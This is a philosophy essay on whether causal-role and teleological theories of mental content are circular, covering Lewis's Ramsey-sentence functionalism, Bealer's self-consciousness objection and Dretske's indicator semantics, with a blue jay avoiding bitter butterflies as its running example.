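# Content determination by causal role: is it circular?

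## Content, causal role and four kinds of circularity

Theories of mental content try to explain how a state inside a person or an animal can be about something outside it, as a belief can be about the weather or a desire about chocolate. Since the 1970s, many philosophers have held that a state means what it does because of what causes it or what it causes. Most of them also accept the everyday idea that people and animals act as they do because of what they think and want. These two views may not be compatible. If a state gets its meaning from its effects, that meaning seems poorly suited to explain those effects, and critics have called several theories circular for this reason. Lynne Rudder Baker, for example, argued that Fred Dretske's account of how an internal state acquires meaning is circular.

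### The bird and the butterfly

Carr describes how a naive young blue jay, after eating just one bitter monarch butterfly and vomiting, avoids butterflies of that sort from then on (*Jay vomiting*, 2019). Dell'Aglio, Stevens and Jiggins found that wild birds learn too (*Avoidance of an aposematically coloured butterfly by wild birds*, 2016). They hung artificial butterflies with an unfamiliar wing pattern in a tropical forest, and predation was significantly lower in the second of two trials at each site.

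Suppose the bird's brain has a state, C, that occurs when a bitter butterfly, F, is near. Before the bad meal, C had no particular effect on the bird's behavior. Since then, C has caused the bird to turn away, a movement we can call M.

It seems that C means "bitter butterfly" because C occurs when such butterflies are near and steers the bird away from them. It also seems that the bird turns away because of what C means, since turning away would make no sense if C meant "ripe berry". The puzzle is whether both claims can be true of the same bird.

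Some philosophers would dispute that C means "bitter butterfly". Philosophers have long disagreed about what a frog's brain represents when the frog snaps at a fly, a dispute that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) covers at length. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the content is that frog food is present, while on Karen Neander's it is closer to "small, dark, moving thing". C might likewise mean "bad food", or only "wings with that pattern". The puzzle remains whichever of these we choose, because each still ties the meaning of C to its causes and effects.

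### Content, vehicle, causal role, function

The *content* of a state is what it is about or represents, here that a bitter butterfly is present. Having content allows a state to be assessed. C is correct if there is such a butterfly and mistaken if there is not. The *vehicle* is the physical state that carries the content, which in the bird is presumably a pattern of neural firing. Unlike the content, the vehicle has a location and a duration.

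*Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013) describes an imaginary machine that shows how content can differ while internal causal role stays the same. The machine takes in two groups of shapes. It cuts each shape in the first group into as many pieces as the second group has members, and each shape in the second group into as many pieces as the first has members. It then joins the pieces in pairs, one from each group. From two shapes and three shapes it produces six, which have the same total area as the original five. A teacher could use the machine to show children multiplication, and a printer could use it to add up the ink that two patterns require. Nothing inside the machine differs between the two uses, yet its output stands for a whole number in the classroom and a continuous quantity in the print shop. Even the way its states are sorted into vehicles changes, because a small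 difference in a shape's size matters to the printer but not to the teacher.

A state's *causal role* is what typically causes it and what it typically causes, alone or together with other states. For example, the sight of certain wings causes state C in a bird, and C causes the bird to turn, at least if the bird is not starving.

A thing's *function* is different from its causal role, though people often use the word for both. Its function is what it is supposed to do, which philosophers usually understand historically, as the past effect that explains why selection or learning kept things of its type. A damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, even though its causal role has changed. Many theorists of content prefer functions to bare causal roles because a thing can fail to perform its function but cannot fail to play the causal role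 it actually plays.

### What a theory of content has to deliver

Most of the theories at issue are naturalistic, meaning that they place thought among the things that the natural sciences describe. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says that such a theory must explain what a representation has its content "because (in virtue of)", without relying on words such as "means", "refers" or "intends". An answer that relied on them would raise the same question again. The encyclopedia's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of explaining that a thought means that Colleen has the measles by saying that it is about Colleen's having the measles. The restriction also applies to functions. The function of a computer's trackpad plausibly depends on what its designers had in mind, so a theory of what minds represent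 cannot treat functions of that kind as basic. Shea adds that a naturalistic account needs illuminating connections between content and facts that are neither semantic nor mental, but need not reduce content to physics.

A theory also has to allow for error. Some harmless butterflies resemble bitter ones, and *Experimental field tests of Batesian mimicry in the swallowtail butterfly Papilio polytes* recounts the naturalist Henry Walter Bates's proposal that predators that have sampled the unpalatable species will also avoid its palatable mimic. When a mimic flies past, C occurs and the bird turns away from edible prey, so C has misrepresented the mimic.

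The simplest causal theory cannot account for this. It holds that C represents bitter butterflies if and only if bitter butterflies cause every occurrence of C. Since mimics also cause C, C must mean "bitter butterfly or harmless mimic", and the bird has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". Solving it requires a principled way to separate the causes that fix the content of C from those that merely trigger C, and the ban on semantic terms makes this difficult. For example, discounting the mimic because it "fools" the bird already assumes that C means something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this covert use of semantic elements as the recurring threat to causal theories, and finds no generally accepted solution. Many theorists have therefore looked beyond the causes of C to what C does for the bird, which brings behaviour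 into the definition of content.

Finally, content should help to explain behaviour. Dretske's example is a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would break even if they had none. Dretske thought that beliefs could not be like that. In a passage that *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes, he wrote that a theory on which meaning makes no causal difference "can be rejected at the outset". *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* similarly distinguishes information that contributes to an explanation from information that is "simply along for the ride".

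Not everyone accepts so strong a requirement. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* describes a man who is about to cycle to a friend's house when his wife asks him to post a letter. Asked later why he posted it, he can mention that he was on his way to his friend. The paper argues that this is a relevant reason even though it did not cause him to post the letter. The case is weaker than it looks, because if he had stayed at home, his wife would not have asked and he would not have posted the letter, and many people take that kind of dependence as the mark of a cause. Some explanations of action may still be non-causal, but giving up causal relevance altogether would put the bird's C in the same position as the soprano's words.

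The problem starts with this last requirement. Shea compares a theory of how a brain processes information to a wiring diagram, and asks what anyone gains by writing meanings next to the nodes. We should be able to describe the causal process in the bird completely, from the light on its retina through C to its muscles, without saying what anything means. Shea answers that the meanings show how the bird's internal states connect with its surroundings. The wiring would be the same in a world without butterflies, and the wiring alone does not show how the bird avoids a bad meal in this one.

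Someone who wants more than this, and wants the meaning of C to explain why C produces M, has a motive for including M in the account of meaning, because a meaning unrelated to what C does could not explain C's effects. But if C's meaning consists partly in the fact that C causes M, then using that meaning to explain why C causes M includes in the explanation the fact to be explained.

### Four different faults

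Critics tend to call all of this "circular". The word covers at least four faults, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

A *definitional circle* is a definition that uses the term it is meant to define. Suppose we say that C means "bitter butterfly" because the bird interprets C as a sign of bitter butterflies. This is circular because to interpret something as a sign of bitter butterflies is to take it to mean "bitter butterfly". David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* describes an appeal to interpretation as a natural first thought about how physical marks and sounds come to have truth conditions. It may be a reasonable start for marks and sounds, but it does not explain how the states that do the interpreting get their content.

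Some definitions only appear circular. Critics say the historical definition of function is circular because a trait's function depends on the history of its type, while its type depends on its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander and Alexander Rosenberg reply that one can first trace the line of inheritance and then divide it where selection for a given effect begins and ends. History determines both the type and the function, so each can be identified without first knowing the other.

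In an *explanatory circle*, one claim explains a first fact by a second, and another claim explains the second by the first, so neither fact has an independent explanation. This can happen even if no word occurs in its own definition. For example, someone might say that an experience is an experience of red because it represents something as red, and that the thing is red because it produces experiences of red. Either claim might be defensible alone. Weger (2022), in *Is Representationalism Committed to Colour Physicalism?*, discusses this problem for philosophers who explain conscious experience by what it represents and also accept the classic view of colours as secondary qualities, roughly powers to produce experiences.

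A *thin explanation* says little more than that the thing explained was disposed to happen. The standard example comes from the mock examination at the end of Molière's comedy *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673). Asked why opium puts people to sleep, the candidate doctor answers that it has a dormitive virtue, that is, a power to put people to sleep. The answer is true and rules out other causes of a patient's sleep, such as boredom, but it doesn't explain how opium works. The counterpart for the bird would be that it turned away because it was in a turning-away state. Artiga's *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* examines the complaint that theories which define content by successful behaviour can give only thin explanations when they explain success by true belief.

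The remaining fault is an *untestable interpretation*, a reading of the evidence chosen so that no result could count against it. If the bird avoids the butterfly, the interpreter concludes that C means "bitter butterfly". If the bird eats the butterfly, the interpreter still concludes that C means "bitter butterfly" and adds that the bird must have been hungry. This kind of excuse can be reasonable. Thompson and Portugal, in *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic?*, found that wild birds can learn to avoid a prey type that used to be palatable, and they think it likely that the demands of raising young and differences in individual personality also affect what a bird will eat. The excuse becomes a fault when nobody checks it, for instance by weighing the bird, and an equally good excuse is available for every other outcome. Labelling neural features by the effects of changing them carries the same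 risk. People can commit this fault even when the theory of content they apply is not circular.

### Constitution, causation and real circles

The word "because" has a different meaning in each of the two statements about the bird. One statement, that C means "bitter butterfly" because of its causal role, is a claim about constitution, or what C's having that meaning consists in. Philosophers often mark this sense with the phrase "in virtue of". The other, that the bird turned away because of what C means, is a claim about causation, or what produced the behaviour.

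The difference is easy to see in other cases. A woman is a widow in virtue of her husband's death. She becomes one the moment he dies, even if she is on another continent and hears nothing for weeks, because no signal has to reach her. By contrast, the illness caused his death, and later events caused her to learn of it.

Two dependences that run in opposite directions form a circle when they connect the same facts, at the same time, under the same relation. A room's temperature controls its heater and the heater controls the temperature, but this isn't circular, because the temperature at noon affects the heater and the heater affects the temperature at one o'clock. Artiga defends historical theories of content in a similar way. If what C did on past occasions, b1 to bn, gives C its meaning, then that meaning can help to explain the next occasion, bn+1, which was not among the facts that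 fixed it. This does seem to break the circle, but the explanation may still be thin. In a passage that Artiga quotes, Nicholas Shea objects that confining the definition to past episodes makes the explanation of the present one no more substantial. An appeal to history also doesn't guarantee that the facts come in the order the explanation needs. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that on Dretske's account C already causes M by the time it has its function, so having the function cannot be what brought C to cause M.

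The same words can also describe different facts. "The bird turns away" can describe a single movement or a standing habit. C's general tendency to cause M could help fix what C means, and that meaning could then help explain a single turn. This explanation too avoids circularity, but it may still be thin, since saying that the bird habitually turns away adds only a little to saying that it turned away this time.

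Strictly, the two statements about the bird are not circular, because they involve different relations, constitution in one and causation in the other. But this still leaves a problem, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. The wife's widowhood could not have caused her husband's death, because it consists in that death. Similarly, if C means "bitter butterfly" in virtue of the present fact that C occurs near such butterflies and causes M, then "C causes M because of what C means" expands into "C causes M because C occurs near bitter butterflies and causes M", and the fact that C causes M cannot help explain itself.

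Peter Godfrey-Smith writes, in a passage that Artiga quotes, that theories linking truth to success can use a belief's correspondence with the world to explain success only if that correspondence is "conceptually distinct from the fact of success". For the bird, the equivalent would be a part of what gives C its content that doesn't already include the turn away. The obvious candidate is the regular occurrence of C near bitter butterflies, since C occurred near them before it affected the bird's movements.

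## Defining mental states by causal role without mentioning content

Unlike the blue jay's state C, which had one typical cause and one typical effect, a human belief has many of each, and most of them involve other mental states. *Functionalism* is the view that a state's causal role makes it the kind of mental state it is, whatever its physical make-up. On this view, pain is roughly whatever state typically results from bodily damage and makes people wince, swear and pull away. That definition doesn't mention human neurons, so an octopus could be in pain too.

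Beliefs are harder to define this way. Suppose Ann believes that it is raining. Her belief will lead her to take an umbrella, but only if she wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep rain off. To describe what her belief does, we have to mention a desire and another belief, and we pick out both by their content. This looks circular, because we can't define the desire first. Her desire to stay dry leads her to take an umbrella only if she believes that it is raining.

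Some circular definitions may be harmless. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, suggests that we might correctly define red and the sensation of red in terms of each other, even though nobody could learn both words that way. But a theory of content has to explain why a state has the content it does, so it needs a way to avoid the circularity.

### The Ramsey-Lewis method

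David Lewis's solution builds on an idea of F. P. Ramsey's, and he gave its general form in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). The 1972 paper introduces it with a detective story. The detective tells everyone in the drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, but everybody can follow, because the detective defines all three at once by the parts they play in the story. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum.

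To do the same for the mind, we start by writing our theory as one long sentence, T. Lewis would use the platitudes that everyone knows about how stimuli, mental states and behaviour affect one another, while other functionalists would use a scientific psychology. T contains the mental terms we want to define, t₁ to tₙ, along with other words that we already understand. We then replace each mental term with a variable, using the same variable each time that term occurs. The result is a formula, T(x₁, …, xₙ), and any series of states that makes it true is a *realisation* of T. The claim that T has at least one realisation is its Ramsey sentence:

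∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ)

Lewis adds that T has only one realisation, y₁ to yₙ:

For all x₁, …, xₙ: T(x₁, …, xₙ) if and only if x₁ = y₁ and … and xₙ = yₙ

The i-th mental term, tᵢ, then names yᵢ, the state in the i-th place.

A theory with one belief, one desire and one action shows how this works. Let T be:

Rain in plain view typically causes the belief that it is raining. A recent soaking typically causes the desire to stay dry. When someone is about to go out, the belief and the desire together typically cause her to take an umbrella, and neither does so alone.

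Replacing the two mental terms gives T(x₁, x₂):

Rain in plain view typically causes x₁. A recent soaking typically causes x₂. When someone is about to go out, x₁ and x₂ together typically cause her to take an umbrella, and neither does so alone.

The formula still mentions rain, but only as weather, not as the content of a belief. The belief that it is raining is defined as the first member of the only pair of states that satisfies the formula, and the desire to stay dry as the second. Neither definition uses the other. The two states still depend on each other, but only as x and y do in x + y = 10 and x − y = 2, where we can solve for both without knowing either beforehand.

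Suppose neuroscientists find that neural states N₁ and N₂ satisfy the formula and that no other pair does. It follows that the belief is N₁. Lewis stresses that we deduce this identity and need not assume it for the sake of a simpler theory.

Our platitudes about the mind are probably wrong in places, and a single false clause would leave T with no realisation. Lewis therefore requires the states to satisfy only most of the platitudes. The detective's listeners would make the same allowance if he said that Y went up to the attic at 11:17 when Y actually went at 11:37.

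Functionalists disagree about what the definition picks out. Lewis identifies the belief with N₁, the state that occupies the role. Most functionalists today say that Ann believes that it is raining if and only if some pair of states satisfies the formula and she is in the first of them. On this version, often called *role functionalism*, N₁ realises the belief but is not identical to it, since a creature with a different brain could have the same belief.

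### What the variables leave behind

The method removes only the terms we set out to define. Lewis lets T contain any other word we already understand, so a definition can meet his standard and still use terms for content. If the toy theory had begun with "seeing that it is raining", it would have assumed a state with content. "Taking an umbrella" also assumes content, though less obviously. If Ann's sleeve sweeps an umbrella into her bag as she reaches for her keys, she leaves with an umbrella, but she hasn't taken one in the sense her beliefs and desires explain. Taking one in that sense involves an intention, and intentions have content.

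The remedy is to treat seeing and intending as further mental states, give them variables as well, and describe only the inputs and outputs in physical terms. But no single movement is common to every way of taking an umbrella. Ann can use either hand, or ask her son to carry it. Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, argues that any way of describing inputs and outputs has a drawback. If we describe them in terms of human bodies, we exclude creatures with different ones. If we describe them abstractly, as signals in and signals out, a rich enough financier could manipulate the economy of Bolivia until its credits and debits had the same organisation as a mind, and few people would conclude that the economy was in pain. The blue jay is an easier case, because an observer can describe its turning away without asking what it intended.

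There is also no limit to the number of things a person can believe, so a theory with a separate variable for every belief would never end. Lewis answers that there is only one state of belief, a relation between people and propositions, much as temperature in centigrade is a relation between objects and numbers. The platitudes can then be general. One example, from Båve's *Self-Consciousness and Reductive Functionalism*, is that if someone believes that doing a certain thing will bring about p, and desires p, then in suitable conditions she does it. We replace "believes" and "desires" with variables and let p stand for any proposition.

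This makes the theory finite, but a principle like Båve's does little to settle which proposition a particular state concerns. Suppose Ann believes that an umbrella will keep the rain off, wants the rain kept off, and takes an umbrella. If we replace "rain" with "snow" throughout her beliefs and desires, the principle is still true of her, as it is under any other reinterpretation that keeps her beliefs and desires matched in this way. We need a different kind of clause to exclude snow, such as the one in the toy theory that links the belief to rain in plain view. The disjunction problem then returns, because a garden sprinkler behind a hedge can cause the same belief.

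Lewis's definitions also fail if several sets of states fit T equally well. Without the clauses about rain and soakings, the toy theory would have this fault, because we could swap N₁ and N₂ and the formula would still be true. Even with those clauses, more than one set of states fits it. When Ann looks at the rain, her retinas are in a distinctive state, and this retinal state together with N₂ also leads her to take an umbrella. Lewis would say that the terms of such a theory name nothing. We can exclude the retinal state by adding that the sound of rain on the roof typically causes x₁ too. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* points out that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realisations and more likely to have none. Lewis thought it reasonable to hope that a good theory would have exactly one, at least within a given species or person.

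Bealer (1997), in *Self-Consciousness*, argues that extra clauses of this kind can't always help, because we can construct a system of artificial properties that interact in exactly the same pattern as mental properties. A functionalist can reply that only natural properties count, which excludes invented ones such as being in N₁ before noon or in N₂ after it. This reply isn't circular, because it doesn't mention content, but it needs an independent standard of naturalness. Researchers who try to match an algorithm to a neural network face a similar problem, since many mappings can fit one network.

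### Awareness of one's own mind

Bealer's main argument concerns mental states that are about other mental states. It starts from a truism: if someone is in pain and introspects, she will be aware that she is in pain. A functionalist theory should include something like this, because it describes how pain and awareness normally interact. But "in pain" occurs in it twice, once for her condition and once for what she is aware of. Replacing the mental terms with variables gives:

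If x has R₁ and R₃, then x stands in relation R₄ to the proposition that x has R₁.

Here R₁ replaces being in pain, R₃ replaces introspecting, and R₄ replaces being aware. According to role functionalists, the properties that satisfy the theory are the physical properties that realise the mental ones. Suppose R₁ is having firing C-fibres, philosophers' stock example of what realises pain. The definition then implies that anyone who is in pain and introspects is aware that her C-fibres are firing. But people don't learn about their C-fibres by introspection.

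The functionalist could replace only the first "in pain" with a variable, but then the definition of pain would use the word "pain". She could instead drop the truism from the theory. Bealer objects that any properties that satisfied the full theory will also satisfy the shorter one, so the C-fibre problem returns, and the shorter theory places even fewer restrictions on what a person can be aware of.

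Båve accepts that this refutes the standard form of role functionalism. Someone who identifies pain with its realiser, as Lewis does, is in a better position. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, a person who is aware of her pain is aware of that firing, though not under that description, just as someone who sees Clark Kent sees Superman without knowing it. Bealer replies that "being in pain" names the same property in every creature, whereas the state that occupies the role may differ between species.

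The argument applies only to creatures that have thoughts about thoughts, so it doesn't undermine every attempt to explain content by causal role. The jay's C, for example, is only about butterflies.

### Picking out inferences by form

Functionalists can try to escape Bealer's dilemma by changing what goes inside the "that" clause. On one popular view, to believe something is to have a sentence of an inner language, sometimes called Mentalese, stored where it is available for reasoning and action. Philosophers call this store the "belief box". On this view, when Ann is aware that she is in pain, the second "pain" corresponds to an inner word, which needn't share a variable with pain itself. But functionalists then have to say what the inner word means.

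*Conceptual role semantics* is the view that the meaning of a word or concept is its role in thought, especially in inference. The usual example is "and". Someone who has the concept will infer that it is raining and cold from the beliefs that it is raining and that it is cold, and will infer either of these from the combined belief. But this account identifies the inferences by the content of the beliefs involved, and the content of the combined belief already includes "and".

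The standard reply identifies the inferences by the form of the inner sentences. Suppose the inner language has a symbol ∗. Whenever A and B are both in the belief box, the system tends to add A∗B, and whenever A∗B is there, it tends to add A and B. This describes only the shapes of sentences and what happens to them, but a symbol for "and" should behave in exactly this way.

The reply works only if the box holds beliefs. In a box of rejected sentences, the same pattern would suit "or", because someone should reject "A or B" if and only if they reject both A and B. So we need to say what makes a box a belief box, for example that perception adds to it and that its sentences combine with desires to produce action. Lewis's method lets us say this without mentioning content. We also need a way to tell when two tokens have the same form. In Shea's machine for cutting up shapes, the printer and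 the teacher would sort the same physical states differently, so the functionalist should use whatever differences the system's own mechanisms respond to.

The form of inference rules is not enough to determine what a word like "rain" means. A rule that leads from "rain" to "wet" has the same form as a rule that leads from "snow" to "white", so we cannot tell from the form which rule is about rain and which is about snow. Some philosophers therefore combine conceptual roles with causal links to the outside world.

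Bealer thinks that conceptual roles can't be used to define the content of words about the mind. On the definition he considers, an inner word has the relation of thinking as its content if it behaves as "thinks" does in our psychological theory. But thinking is one of the relations that functionalists are trying to define, so the definition is circular. Bealer agrees that functionalists could avoid the circle by defining thoughts about non-mental matters first, then thoughts about those thoughts, and so on, but he objects that real thoughts don't keep to such levels. When Descartes thinks that he is thinking something, that very thought makes itself true, even if he is thinking nothing else.

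Båve answers that someone who accepts conceptual role semantics can take the content of the inner word to be a concept rather than a property in the world. We can pick out this concept by its role and give it a variable of its own. The truism about pain then becomes the claim that someone in pain will, in suitable conditions, form a belief containing the concept that plays a certain role. Replacing "pain" with "firing C-fibres" yields only the harmless claim that people with firing C-fibres form beliefs of this kind. However, the theory can't include the statement that the concept of pain refers to pain, because replacing "pain" there would tie the concept to C-fibres again. Båve would leave reference to a separate account, on which a concept refers to whatever best fits the beliefs that contain it.

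This answers the argument as Bealer stated it, but nobody has yet written out the full role of a concept like pain. Båve leaves it open whether the extended theory will work. McCullagh proposes a different repair in *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness*, where he argues that a creature identifies its own mental states by roles that states could also play in creatures with simpler minds. Bealer, replying to a critique by Michael Tooley, maintains that functionalists can use only definitions that don't reduce the mental to anything else.

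### Can a belief cause what defines it?

A definition that avoids every circle may still leave beliefs unable to explain much. An older version of this worry concerned reasons. A cause must be distinct from its effect, but we often can't say what someone's reason is without mentioning the action it is a reason for, as with Ann's desire to take an umbrella. A. I. Melden argued in *Free Action* (1961) that such a logical connection can't be causal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* traces the wider view that reasons are not causes largely to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe. Those who held this view thought that giving someone's reason means making sense of her action or justifying it.

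Donald Davidson replied in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that causal relations hold between events however we describe those events, while logical connections depend on the descriptions. If a short circuit caused a fire, we can call the short circuit "the cause of the fire". The sentence "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is then trivial, but the short circuit still caused the fire. Largely because of Davidson, most philosophers now accept that reasons can be causes.

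His reply shows that Ann's belief can cause her to take the umbrella, but not that it does so because it is a belief that it is raining. The soprano's singing, after all, shatters the glass though the meaning of her words plays no part.

Block's *Can the Mind Change the World?* (1990) argues that a property defined by an effect does not, in general, cause that effect. Suppose, as legend has it, that the red of a matador's cape angers bulls. The cape is then provocative, meaning that it has some property or other that angers bulls. The cape's redness angers the bull, and its provocativeness plays no part. The provocativeness might anger an animal-rights campaigner who knows what the cape is for, but the bull doesn't know this. Role functionalists similarly define believing that it is raining as being in some state or other with certain causes and effects, including taking an umbrella. The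 belief then seems to add nothing to N₁ in causing someone to take an umbrella, just as provocativeness adds nothing to redness in angering the bull.

Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, agrees and shows how easy it is for something to have such a property. A pillowcase on a washing line has the disposition to move exactly as it is now moving when it hangs exactly this way in exactly this wind. If we counted that disposition as a cause of the movement, along with the wind and the cloth, we would be counting the same cause twice.

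One reply is that the belief is its realising state, N₁, as Lewis holds, and so causes whatever N₁ causes. But Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, takes this identity to be contingent, so N₁ could have existed without playing the role of that belief. N₁ moves Ann's arm because of its neural properties, and its being a belief about rain still seems to make no difference. Beebee is willing to accept this, arguing that mental events can be causes even if their mental properties are not causally relevant, and that those properties can still be useful in explanation and in practice. This would not have satisfied Dretske, who wanted the meaning itself to make a difference.

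Another reply is that we learn more from a rich causal role than from any one of its effects. Unlike opium's dormitive virtue, the belief that it is raining has many effects besides the one we want to explain. It also leads Ann to shut the windows and bring in the washing, and if she liked getting wet, it would lead her to go out without a coat. If we say that she took the umbrella because she believed it was raining, we imply that she would have done these other things in other circumstances, and we rule out that she took it as a prop for a play. Lewis makes the related point that, although we seem to cite only particular facts about Ann when we explain her action by her belief and desire, those facts imply that there are states related by law to behaviour in the ways our platitudes describe.

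Beebee doubts that extra causes and effects make a role property causally relevant. She defines a "letter-maker" as anything in a state that her presence at the computer typically helps to cause and that typically makes a letter appear on the screen. When her cat Fang stands on the "k" key, he is a letter-maker, but his paw makes the "k" appear, and his being a letter-maker doesn't help. This seems right, but it leaves open whether a rich role can explain an effect well without being an additional cause of it.

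Explaining behaviour by a state defined by its causal role can at least avoid triviality. Since Lewis's definition requires only most of the platitudes to be true, we can delete the one about umbrellas and see whether the rest still pick out a single state. If they do, then that state's leading people to take umbrellas is a further fact about it, which could have been otherwise. Beebee would object that we can count a cause twice even when its description doesn't entail the effect, so this doesn't make the role property a cause. But it does mean that someone who explains why Ann took her umbrella by citing her belief is saying more than that she was disposed to take it.

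The toy theory has too few clauses to pass this test. Without the umbrella clause, the only condition on x₁ is that rain in plain view typically causes it, and the state of Ann's retinas meets that condition as well as N₁ does. The jay's C has much the same problem. If we leave out the jay's turning away, the rest of C's role is only that it occurs when a bitter butterfly is near, which is also true of states in the jay's eyes.

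## Dretske's account of how an internal state acquires meaning

Like C, the states in the jay's eyes occur when a bitter butterfly is near. But the bad meal gave C a new effect without changing how the eyes work. Fred Dretske based a theory of meaning on changes of this kind in *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

The book begins with a conflict between two explanations of one act. Dretske goes to the kitchen because, he thinks, he is thirsty and believes there is a beer left in the fridge. But his legs move because his muscles contract, and his muscles contract because nerves fire. If biologists can trace every movement back through the nervous system like this, his thirst and his belief seem to have nothing left to explain. Dretske rejected this conclusion. However well biologists explain the movements of his limbs, he wrote, "I remain the expert on what makes me move the way I do" (quoted in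 Lockery and Stich, *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, 1989). He also continued to hold that reasons are causes. Jaegwon Kim's *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (1991) places him with Davidson on this point.

A second problem is specific to meaning. C's meaning depends on butterflies, which are outside the bird, but the bird's muscles respond only to what happens inside it. Ludwig notes that the book does not clearly separate this problem from the first. Dretske later admitted this and agreed that his account should mainly address the second.

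### Indication

Dretske starts with a relation that exists all over nature. C *indicates* F when, in the relevant conditions, C occurs only if F does. If K stands for those conditions, then C indicates F when

P(F | C, K) = 1

According to Ludwig, Dretske did not commit himself to a probability of one in the book, but did so in a reply to critics two years later. The requirement is only that C never occurs without a butterfly. C still indicates butterflies even if the jay misses one that flies behind it.

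Something can indicate a fact even if no one interprets it. In Lockery and Stich's example, a tree's unusually wide fifth ring indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, whether or not anyone ever cuts it down. In a dry region, the same ring may also indicate that the fifth year was wet. Most indicators indicate many things at once. If C indicates a bitter butterfly, it also indicates a butterfly, an insect and something with wings.

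Whether a sign indicates something can depend on local conditions. Where Dretske lived, the doorbell rang only if someone was at the door. In a neighbourhood where animals often press the buttons, an identical bell would not indicate a visitor. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, quotes Dretske's remark that many of the signs animals rely on have only this "local validity".

An indicator cannot be wrong, because if C occurs without F, then C does not indicate F. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, describes someone who sometimes mistakes horses for cows. The state that cows cause in her indicates only "cow or horse", or "cow, horse or large dog" if a large dog can cause it too. This is the disjunction problem again. Dretske accepts this result for indication and concludes that representing something takes more than indicating it.

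### Recruitment and the function of indicating

The extra ingredient comes from learning. Dretske's main example is a rat in a box with a light and a lever, where pressing the lever produces food only while the light is on. Some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on, but at first this state has no effect on the rat's paws. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. After enough repetitions, the state that indicates the light causes the rat to press. This state, rather than some other, gained control of the paw because the food depended on the light. Dretske calls this process *recruitment*.

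The jay learned from a punishment, but by the same process. C came to cause M because C occurred near the butterflies that make birds sick. If C had occurred near every kind of butterfly, most of the meals that followed it would have been good, and the new habit would probably not have lasted.

Lockery and Stich asked whether nervous systems contain anything like this, and found a good match in *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than twenty sensory neurons respond to touch on different parts of the siphon, so each can count as an indicator of touch in one place. When experimenters paired activity in one neuron with a shock to the tail, that neuron came to produce a stronger withdrawal, while an unpaired neuron did not. The training strengthened an existing connection, but Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske's account doesn't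 require new connections, as long as what a neuron indicates explains why its connection was the one to change.

The experiments support that last point less strongly than the rest. They paired the shock with the neuron's activity, and the connection would presumably have changed in the same way if that activity had indicated nothing. What the neuron indicates matters more outside the laboratory, where a touch on the siphon makes the neuron's activity coincide with harm.

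Once learning has recruited C because C indicated F, Dretske says that C has the *function* of indicating F, and that this function gives it "a genuine meaning". Ludwig states the resulting definition:

C represents F if and only if C was recruited to cause some bodily movement because C indicated F.

C can now misrepresent. Suppose the jay learned its lesson where there were no mimics, and one arrives the following summer. C occurs even though no bitter butterfly is near. C still has the function of indicating a bitter butterfly, just as a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, so C misrepresents the mimic. The metal strip in a thermostat has a similar function, but it got that function from an engineer who chose it because it bends as the temperature changes. C got its function from the bird's own learning, so the account doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

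Dretske calls states like C beliefs, or sometimes proto-beliefs. He follows F. P. Ramsey and David Armstrong in thinking of beliefs as maps by which we steer. Richardson (1996) adds in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* that Dretske thought such states might have to be connected with one another before any counted as a full belief.

C indicates many things, and its function is also supposed to single out the one it represents, which is the one that explains its recruitment. Stich doubts that it can. He imagines that the experimenter closes a switch, A, which turns on the light in the rat's box and also closes a second switch, B, which connects the lever to the food. The rat's state then indicates that the light is on, that A is closed, that B is closed, and that pressing the lever will produce food. Most people would say it represents the light. But if B had stayed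 open, there would have been no food and no learning, so the state's correlation with B seems to explain the recruitment just as well as its correlation with the light does. Dretske relies on our ordinary understanding of functions, and Stich finds that his own understanding does not settle which of these things the state represents.

### Behaviour as a process

To show how meaning can explain behaviour, Dretske first says what behaviour is. If a scientist picks up the jay and turns it around, the bird's body moves much as it did before, but the bird has not turned away from anything. A movement is part of an animal's behaviour only if its cause is inside the animal. Dretske therefore identifies behaviour with the whole process of an internal state causing a movement. The jay's behaviour is C's causing M, and M is only the last part of that process.

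Ludwig finds the same distinction in the questions we ask. "Why did my arm rise?" is about an event, and we can answer it by describing what the nerves and muscles did. "Why did I raise my arm?" seems to be about a process. In the jay's case, we can ask why M occurred, and the answer is that C caused it. We can also ask why C causes M rather than some other movement or none.

### Triggering and structuring causes

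Ludwig has a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*, the event that sets off the process at a particular time. But it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. The thermostat does that because someone wired it to the heater. Wiring it was the *structuring cause*, which set up the system so that one event in it brings about another.

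Richardson retells Dretske's example of a car bomb. A terrorist wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car, and the general gets in, turns the key and dies. Turning the key triggered the explosion and explains why it happened at that moment. The terrorist's wiring explains why turning the key set off a bomb instead of starting the engine. The two explanations are compatible, since the general would have survived if either cause had been missing.

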